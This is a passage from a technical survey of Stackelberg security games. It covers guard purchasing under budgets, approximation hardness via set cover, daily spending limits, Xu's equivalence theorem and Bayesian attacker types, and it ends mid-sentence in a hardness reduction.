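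Two guards are more than a cap of 2 requires, and the defender can use the spare time to lower the cap further.

| Guards bought | Lowest cap they can enforce | Coverage of targets 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.82, 0.73, 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

### Searching for the best cap within a budget

A defender with a fixed budget can find the lowest affordable cap by solving the cost problem repeatedly. Suppose a guard costs 100 and the budget is 150. The lowest affordable cap lies between 0 and 6, so the defender first tries the midpoint, 3.

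| Cap tried | Total coverage required | Cost | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 100 | try a lower cap |
| 1.5 | 1.625 | 200 | try a higher cap |
| 2.25 | 1.06 | 200 | try a higher cap |
| 2.625 | 0.91 | 100 | try a lower cap |

Each step halves the remaining range, and after ten steps the defender knows the answer to within 0.01. The search converges to 2.4, the same answer ORIGAMI finds for one guard. With identical guards, the defender could just buy as many as the budget allows and run ORIGAMI. The search is useful when guards differ in price and ability, because it reduces a budget problem to a short series of cost problems.

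### When a lower cap does not help the defender

In a zero-sum game with one attack, the cap also limits the defender's loss, so the lowest affordable cap is the best. With one attack and identical guards, the lowest cap is also best in a general-sum game, by the ORIGAMI argument, but spare coverage in the wrong place can hurt the defender. At the airport, a cap of 1.01 requires coverage of 0.495 at each terminal and none at the car park. Suppose the defender buys a second guard and posts that guard permanently at the car park. Every target still has at least its required coverage and the cap still holds, but the attacker no longer has any reason to hit the car park, so the attack moves to a terminal and the defender loses 100. The defender would do better to post the second guard at the terminals, or even to leave that guard unused.

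With L attacks and additive utility, capping the attacker's payoff from each target at v limits the total payoff to L·v. This limit holds in every game, but the lowest cap may not give the best plan, even in a zero-sum game. In the earlier zero-sum example with one guard and two attacks, the lowest cap is 2.4, which gives the attacker a total of 4.8. The optimal coverage lets the payoff from target 2 exceed 2.4 but reduces the total to 4.67.

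In general-sum games with several attacks, the cap also doesn't determine which targets the defender should deter the attacker from hitting. In the knapsack example from the previous section, different plans hold the attacker to the same total, but the defender's loss ranges from 10 to 25. The defender could choose a set of targets to protect from attack, compute the coverage this requires and find the cheapest guards that provide it. But the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of targets, so being able to find the cheapest guards quickly does not make the whole problem easy.

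Buying more guards can sometimes remove the need to choose which targets to protect. In that example, deterring the attacker from all three real targets takes 1.6 guards, so a second guard reduces the loss from 10 to 0 and leaves no knapsack problem to solve.

The defender could also cap its own expected loss from an attack on any single target. This requires no knowledge of what the attacker wants, but it can waste money on targets that no attacker would choose. *Computing Game-Theoretic Solutions and Applications to Security* (Conitzer, 2012) uses the following game to illustrate the general problem, with the row player's payoff listed first.

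| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

A row player who maximizes their worst-case payoff plays Down, which guarantees at least 1. But the column player always does better with Right, so the row player should play Up and get 3 instead of 2. At the airport, no defence could meet a loss cap below 100, because a guard can only deter an attack on a terminal, not reduce its damage.

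### A greedy method for different kinds of guard

Minimizing the defender's cost becomes hard when resources differ in price and in what they can protect. Bhattacharya, Conitzer and Munagala gave an efficient algorithm that keeps the cost within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

A standard greedy method achieves such a ratio in a simple version of the problem, where each guard has a price and a list of targets and can stand at one of them at a time. The derivation below shows where the logarithm comes from, though the 2011 algorithm may work differently.

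1. For any set of guards, compute how much of the required coverage they can deliver together. Coverage of target t counts only up to r(t). This is a maximum-flow problem, in which each guard supplies one unit of time and each target accepts at most r(t), and it takes polynomial time to solve.
2. For each guard not yet bought, compute how much this total would rise per unit of price.
3. Buy the guard with the highest figure, and repeat until every requirement is met.
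4. Turn the resulting probabilities into daily rosters with the Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem, as Korzhyk and colleagues did for a fixed stock.

Suppose four targets each need a coverage of 1/4. A roving guard who can go anywhere costs 13 and could meet all four requirements alone. Each target also has its own guard, who can stand only there, and these four guards cost 3, 4, 6 and 12.

| Purchase | Roving guard's price per target still uncovered | Cheapest remaining single-target guard |
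|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 13 | 12 |

At each step, a single-target guard is slightly better value than the roving guard, so the greedy method buys all four single-target guards for 25. The roving guard alone would have cost 13.

The method can't overspend by much more than this, because the more guards the defender already owns, the less required coverage another one adds. Let C be the cost of the cheapest sufficient set of guards, and let g be the amount of required coverage still missing after the defender's purchases so far. Buying the whole cheapest set would supply all of g, so at least one guard in it must supply g/C or more per unit of price, and the greedy method picks a guard at least as good. Spending x therefore shrinks the gap to at most g·e^(−x/C), so halving it costs at most about 0.7·C. The logarithm comes from the number of halvings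 needed before nothing is missing.

Laurence Wolsey gave a sharper analysis of this kind of greedy method in 1982. If every requirement is a multiple of 1/D, the ratio is at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D,

which is close to the natural logarithm of D. In the example D is 4, so the bound is 2.08, and the greedy method's actual ratio is 25/13, or 1.92. If the defender sets all requirements in whole percentages, the bill is never more than 5.2 times the minimum. If every target either needs certain protection or needs none, D is 1 and the greedy method finds the cheapest purchase exactly.

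### The link to set cover

Any algorithm for the general cost problem must also be able to solve the set cover problem, which is to find the cheapest group of sets that together include every element, when each set has a price. Suppose each resource protects a fixed set of targets at the same time, as a camera might watch several gates, and every target must be protected with probability 1. Randomising doesn't help, because every target needs protection every day. The defender therefore has to solve a set cover problem to find the cheapest resources that together protect every target.

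Set cover is NP-hard. Uriel Feige proved in 1998, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on an approximation ratio of ln(n) by any constant factor, where n is the number of elements. Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved in 2014 that P ≠ NP is enough. A logarithmic ratio is therefore the best possible for the general cost problem, apart from constant factors.

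The problem remains this hard even if each guard can stand at only one target at a time. Suppose there are n targets and each needs a coverage of 1/n. A guard can divide the day among all the targets on his list and give each at least 1/n, but a target on nobody's list gets no coverage, so the defender again has to buy guards whose lists together include every target. When the stock of guards is fixed, Korzhyk and colleagues showed how to solve this kind of game in polynomial time, even for guards with different lists. Deciding which guards to buy is thus harder than deciding how to deploy them. The purchase is also harder when targets need only low coverage than when they need certain protection, because low coverage lets one guard serve many targets and so allows more ways to combine the lists.

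The ratio is lower when each resource protects only a few targets. If the defender must protect every target with certainty and no resource protects more than three, the greedy algorithm's cost is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, times the minimum. If none protects more than two, a matching algorithm finds the cheapest purchase exactly in polynomial time.

Schedules can make the problem harder to approximate than set cover. The 2010 proof shows that when different guards each choose among pairs of targets, even deciding whether all the guards together can protect every target is NP-hard. If only those guards were for sale, no polynomial-time algorithm could always find a sufficient purchase when one exists, at any price, unless P equals NP. An approximation algorithm therefore needs simpler schedules or the option of buying several guards of the same kind.

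*Security Games with Protection Externalities* studied resources that also protect neighbouring targets. Computing the optimal Stackelberg strategy is then NP-hard, even when the stock of resources is fixed. The paper's algorithm, CLASPE, adds deployments to an LP as they are needed and speeds up the search for them with a greedy method that has a constant approximation ratio. To guarantee protection for every target at the lowest cost, a defender would have to choose locations whose neighbourhoods together include every target, which is another set cover problem.

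### Full coverage at an uncertain price

An approximate solution still meets every coverage requirement. At the airport, a poor algorithm might buy two guards when one would be enough, but each terminal would still get its required coverage of 0.495. The defender would waste the price of one guard but avoid the loss of 100 that a small shortfall in coverage could cause.

The defender can also estimate how much it is overpaying before it buys anything. Let k(i) be the price of guard i, let x(i) be 1 if the defender buys that guard and 0 otherwise, and let y(i, t) be the coverage that guard i gives target t, which is 0 if t is not on the guard's list. The cheapest purchase is then the solution of this mixed-integer program, which one can derive from the definition of the problem:

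- minimise Σ k(i)·x(i),
- subject to Σ y(i, t) = r(t) for every target t, summing over guards,
- and Σ y(i, t) ≤ x(i) for every guard i, summing over targets,
- and y(i, t) ≤ r(t)·x(i) for every guard i and target t.

Allowing each x(i) to be fractional, as in branch and bound, gives an LP whose optimum is a lower bound on the minimum cost. In the example with the roving guard, this bound is 13, while the greedy solution costs 25, so a much cheaper purchase may exist. Without the last constraint, the LP solution would include a quarter of each single-target guard, and the bound would be only 6.25.

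Overpaying is more serious when the budget is fixed. If the algorithm's ratio is 5.2, a defender who searches for the lowest affordable cap is guaranteed only to do as well as the best plan costing a little under a fifth of the budget. A smaller budget can mean much weaker protection. In the three-target example, the lowest cap rises from 1.09 to 2.4 when the defender can afford only one guard instead of two.

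Meeting the requirements also helps only if they are right. If an unguarded terminal is worth 2.1 to the attacker instead of 2, a coverage of 0.495 reduces its value to 1.06, and the attacker prefers it to the car park. The defender could raise the requirement to 0.55, which would be enough for any value up to about 2.24. But the two terminals would then need 1.1 guards in total, so the defender would have to buy a second guard.

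## 2013 to 2022: a budget that limits each deployment

A hospital that wants to stop employees from looking up patients' records without good reason can check only some of the accesses. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) modelled this as a security game with one inspector, in which the defender also chooses how severely to punish violations. A harsher punishment deters the attacker more but is also worse for the defender, for example because a climate of fear harms the hospital's work. The attacker's payoff contains the product of the punishment and the coverage probability, so the problem can no longer be solved as an LP. Their algorithm still finds a strategy within any chosen margin of the best payoff in polynomial time.

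Blocki and colleagues ended the article by noting that an attacker who hits several targets and a defender with a budget both raise difficult algorithmic questions. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) added more inspectors, each of whom can check only certain targets, but kept the single attack.

For the budget, they cited the 2011 work in which the defender pays once to buy guards. A budget can also limit what the defender does each day. Suppose guarding target t for a day costs k(t) and the defender has B to spend. How hard the game is depends on whether B limits average spending or spending on every day.

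### Average and daily budgets

A limit on average spending is one linear constraint on the coverage probabilities:

Σ k(t)·c(t) ≤ B.

A limit on average cost replaces the limit on the number of guards in the LP for each target, and the game stays easy to solve. The defender doesn't need rosters, because guarding each target t independently with probability c(t) gives the right average cost. *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets* (2012) used LPs of this kind for targets with several possible security configurations, each with its own cost. ORIGAMI also works if it multiplies the coverage that each target requires by the target's cost k(t) and stops when the budget is spent.

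A daily spending limit can restrict the defender more than a limit on average spending. Suppose there are two targets, each worth 1 to the attacker if unguarded and 0 if guarded. Guarding either one costs 3, and the budget is 5 a day. If the budget limits only average daily spending, the defender can guard each target with probability 5/6, and the attacker expects 1/6. If the limit applies every day, the defender can guard only one target a day and leaves 2 unspent. The best coverage is then 1/2 each, and the attacker expects 1/2.

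Setting the budget for a few days instead of one can remove the difference. With a budget of 15 for every three days, the defender can guard both targets on two days and one target on the third, which restores the coverage of 5/6. An average limit therefore suits money for fuel or overtime, which the defender can save for later, while a daily limit suits staff on shift or vehicles in the garage.

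Under a daily limit, the coverage probabilities must be a weighted average of sets of targets that the defender can guard together within that limit. There can be exponentially many such sets, and in general no short list of constraints describes their averages.

### One theorem for many kinds of limit

Xu (2016) proved a theorem in *The Mysteries of Security Games* that covers the daily budget and many other limits on what the defender can deploy. The theorem relates solving the game to the simpler problem of finding the defender's best response, which is the feasible set of targets with the greatest total weight. The weight of target t is the defender's average gain from guarding it, w(t) = q(t)·(D′(t) − D(t)), where q(t) is again the attack probability. Some limits make the best response harder to find than others.

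| What limits the defender | Best-response problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A number of identical guards | pick the heaviest targets | polynomial |
| Guards with different lists of targets | matching guards to targets | polynomial |
| Patrols that move between positions over time | cheapest flow through a network | polynomial |
| Schedules of three or more targets | maximum coverage | NP-hard |
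| Screening teams that share equipment | packing | NP-hard |
| A daily budget | knapsack | NP-hard |

For one attack and any fixed collection of feasible sets, Xu proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for the best response exists if and only if one exists for each of these problems:

- computing a minimax strategy in zero-sum games,
- computing an optimal Stackelberg strategy in general-sum games,
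- computing the Nash equilibrium that is best, or worst, for the defender.

The algorithms have to work for all weights and all payoffs, because a game with special payoffs can be easier than its best-response problem. For example, suppose ten junctions are all joined to each other by roads, and a guard at a junction covers every road that meets there. If all 45 roads are equally valuable, a defender with three guards should pick three junctions at random, which covers each road with probability 24/45. But the best-response problem is to find the best junctions for arbitrary weights on the roads, which is NP-hard when the numbers of junctions and guards can grow.

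### From the best response to the game

The first half of the proof extends the method that Korzhyk and colleagues used in 2010 for schedules of two targets, which solves the dual of the enormous LP. For a zero-sum game, the dual is the LP for the attacker's side:

- minimise r + Σ q(t)·D(t),
- subject to r ≥ Σ w(t), summing over the targets in S, for every feasible set S,
- with Σ q(t) = 1 and every q(t) ≥ 0.

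Here r is the most the defender can gain from guards against the attack probabilities q(t). To check whether a proposed r and q(t) satisfy every constraint, an algorithm computes the defender's best response, which is the heaviest set. If that set weighs no more than r, all the constraints hold. Otherwise, the constraint for that set fails.

The ellipsoid method can solve an LP with only this kind of check. It starts with an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an oval, large enough to contain the best solution. If the centre violates a constraint, that constraint rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the method encloses the rest in a smaller one. If the centre satisfies every constraint, the method cuts away the half with worse objective values. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of variables and the length of the numbers, and does not depend on the number of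 constraints. The solution to the dual also yields the defender's mixed strategy, which needs at most n + 1 deployments.

A general-sum game requires one such LP for each target the attacker might hit, as in the basic Stackelberg method. The best-response algorithm can check each LP's dual in the same way.

For Nash equilibrium, Xu started from the 2011 result that a security game with one attack has the same defender equilibrium strategies as a related zero-sum game. That gives one equilibrium, but others may be better or worse for the defender. Finding the best equilibrium for one player is NP-hard in general two-player games, but it is easy here because of the interchange property. The defender's coverage in the equilibrium already found forms an equilibrium with every equilibrium strategy of the attacker, so the solver can keep that coverage fixed. The defender's payoff is then Σ q(t)·d(t)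 with d(t) fixed, which is linear in the attack probabilities. (Xu reached the same conclusion by a longer calculation.) The attacker's equilibrium strategies are the solutions of a set of linear constraints, which the best-response algorithm can again check, so LPs can find both the best and the worst equilibrium for the defender.

### From the game to the best response

The other half of the proof, which is more surprising, shows that a method for solving all the zero-sum games for a given collection of feasible sets can also be used to find the heaviest set for any weights. So no method can avoid the best-response problem, even by exploiting the structure of a security game.

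The main step uses a game solver to test whether the defender can deliver some proposed coverage. Given coverage probabilities c(t) above zero, build a zero-sum game in which the defender gets 0 if the attacked target is unguarded and 1/c(t) if it is guarded. With exactly the proposed coverage, the defender expects 1 from an attack on any target. The value of the game is therefore at least 1 if and only if the defender can guard every target at least as often as proposed. (Targets with a proposed coverage of zero pay 1 unguarded and 2 guarded, so they never affect the test.)

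In the example with two targets and a daily budget of 5, proposed coverage of 0.6 for each target leads to a game in which a guarded target is worth 1/0.6, or about 1.67, to the defender. The defender can cover each target only half the time and gets 0.83, so the proposal fails. Proposed coverage of 0.7 and 0.3 leads to payoffs of 1.43 and 3.33. The defender can get 1 by guarding the first target on 70% of days and the second on the remaining days, so this proposal passes.

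Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver had shown that a test of this kind is enough to maximise any linear function over a region with flat sides, if one point of the region is known. Here zero coverage is such a point. Maximising Σ w(t)·c(t) over the deliverable coverage probabilities gives the heaviest feasible set, because a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of the region and the corners are single deployments.

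The test also accepts coverage lower than the defender can actually choose, such as one leg of an air marshal's round trip. Since no weight is negative, leaving out targets never increases the total, so the maximum is still correct. But if some weights are zero, the solver might return only part of a deployment. Xu avoided this by adding a small positive amount to every weight. The amount is too small to change which deployments are best, but it makes a whole deployment score higher than any part of it.

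The theorem implied that one family of zero-sum games with moving targets is NP-hard to solve. Researchers had already shown that computing the best response in these games is NP-hard, but they did not know whether solving the games was too. The theorem also extended the hardness result of *Security Games with Protection Externalities* from optimal Stackelberg strategies to minimax strategies in zero-sum games.

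### Solving the game with a knapsack table

With a daily budget, finding the best response is a knapsack problem in which each target t is an item with weight k(t) and value w(t), and B is the weight limit. By Xu's theorem, solving the game is therefore NP-hard for all three solution concepts, even with a single attack.

The problem is only weakly hard. If the prices and the budget B are whole numbers, the usual dynamic programming table finds the best response in about n·B steps, and combining it with the ellipsoid method gives a pseudopolynomial algorithm for the whole game. The table must have a column for each amount of money rather than each possible total value, because the weights w(t) that arise in the calculation can be fractions with many digits. Only the prices and the budget need to be small, so the players' payoffs can have many digits too.

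In practice, solvers usually replace the ellipsoid method with column generation, which works with a short list of deployments:

1. Solve the LP for the deployments on the list.
2. Read off the attacker's probabilities q(t) from its dual and compute the weights w(t).
3. Find the best deployment for these weights with the knapsack table.
4. If it improves on the current strategy, add it to the list and repeat. Otherwise stop.

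*Mixed Strategies for Security Games with General Defending Requirements* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that amounts to a zero-sum game with a daily budget of 4.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of guarding it | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Loss if attacked unguarded | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Best coverage, average budget | 5/8 | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| Best coverage, daily budget | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

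Suppose the list begins with the deployment that guards targets 1 and 3. The attacker hits target 2, so all the weight is there, and the defender's best response is to guard targets 2 and 3. The LP now divides the time equally between the two deployments. The attacker's best reply is to hit targets 1 and 2 with equal probability. No affordable deployment does better against that, so the method stops with an expected loss of 1. With an average budget, the loss would be 3/4. Under the daily limit, the defender has 1 left over every day and can spend it only on target 3. That target is therefore always guarded, although half as much coverage would still leave the attacker no better off there than at an unguarded target 2.

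If the prices have too many digits for a table, the defender can accept an approximate best response. Some knapsack algorithms come within any chosen percentage of the best value in polynomial time. Xu points out that such an algorithm also yields a nearly minimax strategy through no-regret learning. In each round, the simulated attacker shifts probability towards the targets that have been most profitable so far, and the defender chooses a nearly best deployment against the new probabilities. The average of the defender's deployments approaches the nearly minimax strategy.

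### A budget and several attacks

The equivalence does not hold when the number of attacks can grow. With identical guards, the best response is trivial to compute, but Korzhyk and colleagues had proved in 2011 that computing the optimal Stackelberg strategy is NP-hard. Xu left open how the two problems are related when the attacker can hit several targets. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* addressed the question a year later, for targets whose losses depend on each other.

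In a zero-sum game with additive utility, computing an optimal strategy for a budget and several attacks is no harder than for the budget alone. The LP for L attacks from the section on Stackelberg and Nash strategies still works with the added constraint that the defender's coverage be deliverable within the daily budget, and the knapsack table can enforce this constraint. The combined method takes pseudopolynomial time for any number of attacks.

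The budget can make a general-sum game hard even if the defender cannot influence the attacker. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) contains a short proof. An attacker can take any number of routes, each to its own target. A sensor on route i costs c(i) and detects an intrusion half the time. The attacker gets 1 from an undetected intrusion and −1/4 from a detected one. Even a route with a permanent sensor is worth 3/8 to the attacker on average, so the attacker always takes every route. The defender loses v(i) if an intrusion on route i goes undetected and gains v(i) if a sensor detects it, so a sensor raises the defender's expected payoff on that route from −v(i) to 0.

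The defender therefore has to choose the sensors with the greatest total v(i) that fit the budget. Randomising doesn't help, because a mixture of deployments is never better than the best deployment in it. In the 2011 reduction from knapsack, the defender had to choose which attacks to deter. Here no attack can be deterred, and the problem is hard only because of the budget.

### Approximating zero-sum allocation games

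For other limits on the defender, even an approximate answer can be hard to find. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* studied zero-sum games in which the defender fills in a table of whole numbers, with a row for each resource and a column for each thing it can be assigned to. Rules set minimum or maximum totals for groups of cells. For air marshals, the columns are schedules, each marshal takes at most one schedule, and no flight may have two marshals.

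An approximation algorithm for these games yields one for the best-response problem with the same ratio. The proof builds a game with a single target and makes the probability of protecting it proportional to the total weight of the allocation. A strategy with at least half of the best possible payoff, for example, then has an average weight of at least half the maximum. At least one allocation in the mixture must weigh at least as much as the average, and the algorithm can find it. Any limit on how well the best response can be approximated therefore also applies to these games.

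In the worst case, no approximation ratio can be guaranteed, because even finding an allocation that obeys the rules can be NP-hard. Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues (2018) proved in *Scaling-up Stackelberg Security Games Applications using Approximations* that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for air marshals or passenger screening can guarantee a ratio of n^(1−ε) for any ε above zero, where n measures the size of the problem. A daily budget alone is much easier to handle, because the knapsack problem can be approximated as closely as one likes.

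Their practical method starts with a small LP that ignores whether the defender can deliver the coverage, so its value is at least as good as the true optimum. Each marshal then draws a schedule at random with the probabilities from the LP. If two marshals are assigned to the same flight, the method cancels assignments until the roster is valid, starting with schedules that contain many double-booked flights. It repeats this for each daily roster the defender needs. For passenger screening, a similar repair step first removes checks that exceed the capacity of the equipment, preferably from large groups of passengers, where each check matters least. It then assigns the passengers who still need screening to other equipment.

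In tests with ten marshals and 1,000 schedules of five flights each, column generation reached the one-hour limit at 700 flights. The new method took a few seconds at that size and less than five seconds for 3,500 flights, about the number of international flights that leave the United States each day. The 1,000-fold speed-up comes from this comparison. The loss in quality was 19% with 300 flights and 5% with 900.

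The improvement from 19% to 5% is less impressive than it looks. The defender lost 1 if the attacked flight was guarded and between 2 and 10 if it was not, and ten marshals can cover at most 50 flights. With 900 flights, a defender with no marshals would lose 10, and a rough calculation shows that even perfect use of this coverage would reduce the loss only to about 7.6. A 5% shortfall is then about 0.4, or a sixth of the largest reduction the marshals could achieve. The guarantee that Sinha and colleagues proved for air marshals is much weaker than the measured results. It is a ratio of 2^C times the number of marshals, where C is the largest number of other flights that share a schedule with any one flight. In these tests C was at least 4, so the ratio was at least 160.

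The results were stronger for passenger screening, where the exact method took an hour for 110 flights and the new one took ten seconds. The new method's loss was at most 1.5%. When Sinha and colleagues made the repairs by removing checks from the smallest groups first, the defender's loss at 110 flights was almost 35% higher.

### Targets that need a minimum amount

Bai and colleagues worked out how much worse the defender does under a daily limit than under an average one. In their model, the defender divides a fixed supply among the targets, as a government might divide vaccine doses among cities. A target is protected only if it receives at least a certain threshold amount. The game is zero-sum with one attack, and an attack on a protected target does no harm. Since giving a target less than its threshold is useless, the threshold is in effect the price k(t) of guarding it, and the supply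 is the daily budget B.

If the defender can't randomise, the best plan is easy to find. The attacker will hit the most valuable unprotected target, so the defender protects targets in order of value until the next one no longer fits. This plan can be much worse than the best mixed strategy. For example, if the defender has a supply of 2 and there are four targets worth 3, 3, 3 and 1 that each need 1, a fixed plan always leaves a target worth 3 unprotected, and the defender loses 3. Protecting two of the three most valuable targets at random reduces the expected loss to 1.

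Finding the best mixed strategy is NP-hard, even if all the targets have the same value. Bai and colleagues proved this directly from the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly half the total. Each number becomes the price of protecting a target worth 1, and the budget is half the total. If the prices are 2, 3 and 5, the budget is 5. The defender can protect the first two targets on half the days and the third on the other half, for an expected loss of 1/2. If the prices are 3, 3 and 4, the budget is again 5, but the defender can't afford to protect two targets at once. The best strategy is then to protect each target a third of the time, for an expected loss of 2/3. The loss can be as low as 1/2 only if the numbers split evenly, because otherwise every deployment leaves some of the budget unspent.

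The cost of the daily limit is nevertheless small when the budget is large compared with the price of any one target. Let F(B) be the lowest possible loss with an average budget of B, M(B) the lowest with a daily budget, and K the highest price. Bai and colleagues proved that

F(B) ≤ M(B) ≤ F(B − K).

The daily limit hurts the defender no more than reducing an average budget by the cost of protecting the most expensive target. A linear program computes both bounds.

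The upper bound comes from a method that turns coverage probabilities into daily deployments. Each deployment guards the targets that still need the most coverage, as many as the budget allows. If the defender can't afford to guard every target tied for first place, the method takes them in a fixed cycle, with each deployment starting where the last one stopped. Once a starting point recurs, every target in the cycle has been guarded the same number of times. While the budget is too small to guard every target that still needs coverage, each deployment costs more than B − K, because otherwise the defender could afford another target. The desired coverage costs at most B − K on average, so the deployments need a total probability of no more than 1. The method uses at most about n² deployments and takes time proportional to n³·log(n).

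The argument concerns only coverage, so it also applies to general-sum games, where the defender can deliver any coverage that costs at most B − K on average. But the defender's payoff may then be far below the best one, because a slightly smaller budget can lead a general-sum attacker to choose a target that is much worse for the defender, as in the example of the airport with two terminals.

Because F is convex, the gap between M(B) and F(B) is at most K/B times the difference between F(B) and the loss without protection. If the budget is a hundred times the highest price, the daily limit raises the defender's loss by at most 1% of that difference. In the example with three targets, where B is 4 and K is 3, the bounds only narrow the loss to between 0.75 and 1.67.

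### A few good deployments

A police force may not want thousands of different rosters. Finding the best mixture of even two deployments is NP-hard, so Bai and colleagues proposed a heuristic called Patching. It starts with the best single deployment and adds one more in each round, like column generation. To choose the new deployment, it ranks the targets by their current expected loss and protects as many as it can from the top of the list, whereas column generation solves a knapsack problem. If an earlier deployment already protects all the targets this would protect, Patching ranks the targets at random. An LP then computes the best probabilities for all the deployments found so far. A round is certain to reduce the defender's loss if the new deployment protects every target that ties for the highest expected loss.

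They tested the method on six real networks, with random values from 1 to 9 and random thresholds from 1 to 10. The budget was a fifth of the amount needed to protect everything. The table shows three of the networks.

| | 1,005 targets | 36,692 targets | 262,111 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the loss, F(B) | 4.139 | 4.273 | 4.293 |
| Loss, Patching with 5 rounds | 4.41 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
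| Loss, Patching with 30 rounds | 4.161 | 4.291 | 4.319 |
| Loss, method behind the upper bound | 4.161 | 4.273 | 4.293 |
| Deployments in that method | 268 | 2,592 | 9,957 |
| Seconds, Patching with 30 rounds | 2.3 | 73 | 523 |
| Seconds, method behind the upper bound | 0.2 | 214 | 9,370 |

Using thirty deployments is almost as good as using thousands, and using five gives a result within about 7% of the lower bound. On the smallest network, the method with the proven bound was faster and gave equally good results.

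These tests are weak evidence about tight budgets. Connections between targets don't matter in this version of the game, so the networks supplied only the number of targets, and the values and thresholds were random. Even in the smallest test, the budget was about 1,100 and no target needed more than 10, so the bounds already guaranteed that the daily limit would hardly matter. A defender whose budget covers only two or three targets a day faces a much larger gap, but can also list every deployment within the budget and solve the LP exactly.

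Bai and colleagues also let targets share resources with their neighbours in the network, as nearby patrols might help each other. The upper bound then fails, because for any multiple of the supply there is a network on which a defender with that multiple and a daily limit still does worse than the LP value for the original supply. Patching still works, and its results levelled off after about ten rounds on the three networks they tried. They lacked a lower bound good enough to tell how close those results were to the optimum.

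## 2016 to 2026: attackers whose aims are uncertain

The models so far assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants. An airport police force often doesn't, because the same patrols have to discourage both terrorists and car thieves. Game theorists model this as a Bayesian game with several attacker types, each with its own payoffs. The defender knows how likely each type is, but only the attacker knows which type it is.

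Suppose a defender has one guard to protect a terminal and a car park. The defender loses 10 from an attack on the terminal when it is unguarded and 2 from an attack on the car park when it is unguarded, whichever type of attacker is responsible. A terrorist gains 4 from attacking the unguarded terminal and 1 from attacking the unguarded car park, while a thief gains 1 from the terminal and 4 from the car park. An attack on a guarded target gives everyone zero. The defender can find the optimal Stackelberg strategy by solving one linear program for each way of assigning a target to every attacker type.

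| Terrorist attacks | Thief attacks | Lowest loss if 10% are terrorists | Lowest loss if 20% are terrorists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Car park | 1.16 | 1.68 |
| Car park | Car park | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Terminal | Terminal | 8 | 8 |
| Car park | Terminal | not possible | not possible |

If 10% of attackers are terrorists, the guard should spend a fifth of the time at the terminal. If 20% are, the guard should spend four fifths of the time there, which is just enough to make the terrorists attack the car park instead. The best plan switches from the first to the second when the share of terrorists passes about 16%. A defender who slightly misjudges a share near 16% may therefore choose the other plan, but the two plans are almost equally good at that point.

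With n targets and k types, there are n^k LPs. For 20 targets, that is 8,000 LPs with three types and about 10¹³ with ten. In *Playing Games for Security*, Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) replaced these LPs with a single mixed-integer program, DOBSS, which became the solver for ARMOR. DOBSS has one 0/1 variable for each combination of type and target. Twenty targets and ten types need only 200 such variables, although finding their best values can still take exponential time.

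The problem stays easy if the defender loses what the attacker gains, whichever type attacks. Let p(i) be the probability of type i and a(i, t) that type's expected payoff from target t. The defender minimises Σ p(i)·x(i), subject to x(i) ≥ a(i, t) for every type and target. This is a single LP because x(i) equals type i's best payoff at the optimum, so the defender does not have to choose which target each type should attack.

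### Catcher-evader games

Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk's catcher-evader games of 2016 cover both several attacks and several types. One catcher faces one or more evaders at a set of sites. Each player has a fixed amount of a resource to divide among the sites, with a limit on how much it can put at each. If a player puts x at a site and the other side puts y there, the player's payoff from that site is

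β·x + γ·y + δ·x·y,

where the three coefficients depend on the player and the site. For the catcher, y is the total from all the evaders, and for an evader it is the catcher's amount. The coefficient δ is positive for the catcher, who gains from meeting evaders, and negative for the evaders.

In a security game, the defender is the catcher, x is the coverage probability, and the evaders' resources are attack probabilities. At target t, the defender's coefficients are β = 0, γ = D(t) and δ = D′(t) − D(t), and the attacker's are β = A(t), γ = 0 and δ = A′(t) − A(t).

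| | One type, L attacks | Several types, one attack each |
|---|---|---|
| Number of evaders | 1 | one for each type |
| An evader's total resource | L | the probability of that type |
| Limit at each site | 1 | the probability of that type |

In the airport example with 10% terrorists, one evader has 0.1 of an attack to place and the other has 0.9. If a type makes several attacks, its total is its probability times the number of attacks, but its limit at each target is still its probability. Since the catcher's payoff depends only on the evaders' combined total at each target, the defender's loss at a target must be the same whichever type attacks it. The zero-sum game with several types therefore fits the framework only if all the types have the same payoffs.

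The table also shows two ways the Stackelberg problem can become hard. When one type makes several attacks, the difficulty comes from the limit of 1, which makes the attacker spread out its attacks. When each type makes one attack, the limits have no effect, and the difficulty comes from the types responding differently to the same coverage.

### Hard even with small numbers

Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that the Stackelberg problem is NP-hard for Bayesian games in general. Their result left open whether security games with one attack were an easy special case. Li and colleagues later proved that this case is *strongly* NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even if all the numbers in it are small.

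The following reduction from satisfiability, which may differ from theirs in its details, shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a formula made of clauses, such as

(x or y) and (not x or not y).

Each of the four entries becomes a target, and fully guarding a target stands for choosing that entry to make its clause true. The defender gets 1 if the attacker chooses one of these targets. Two more targets are added, a good one that gives the defender 2 if attacked and a bad one that gives 0. Guards never change the defender's payoff from an attack, so they affect only which target the attacker chooses. The defender has enough guards for every entry and may leave some idle.

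The attacker types, all equally likely, are of two kinds:

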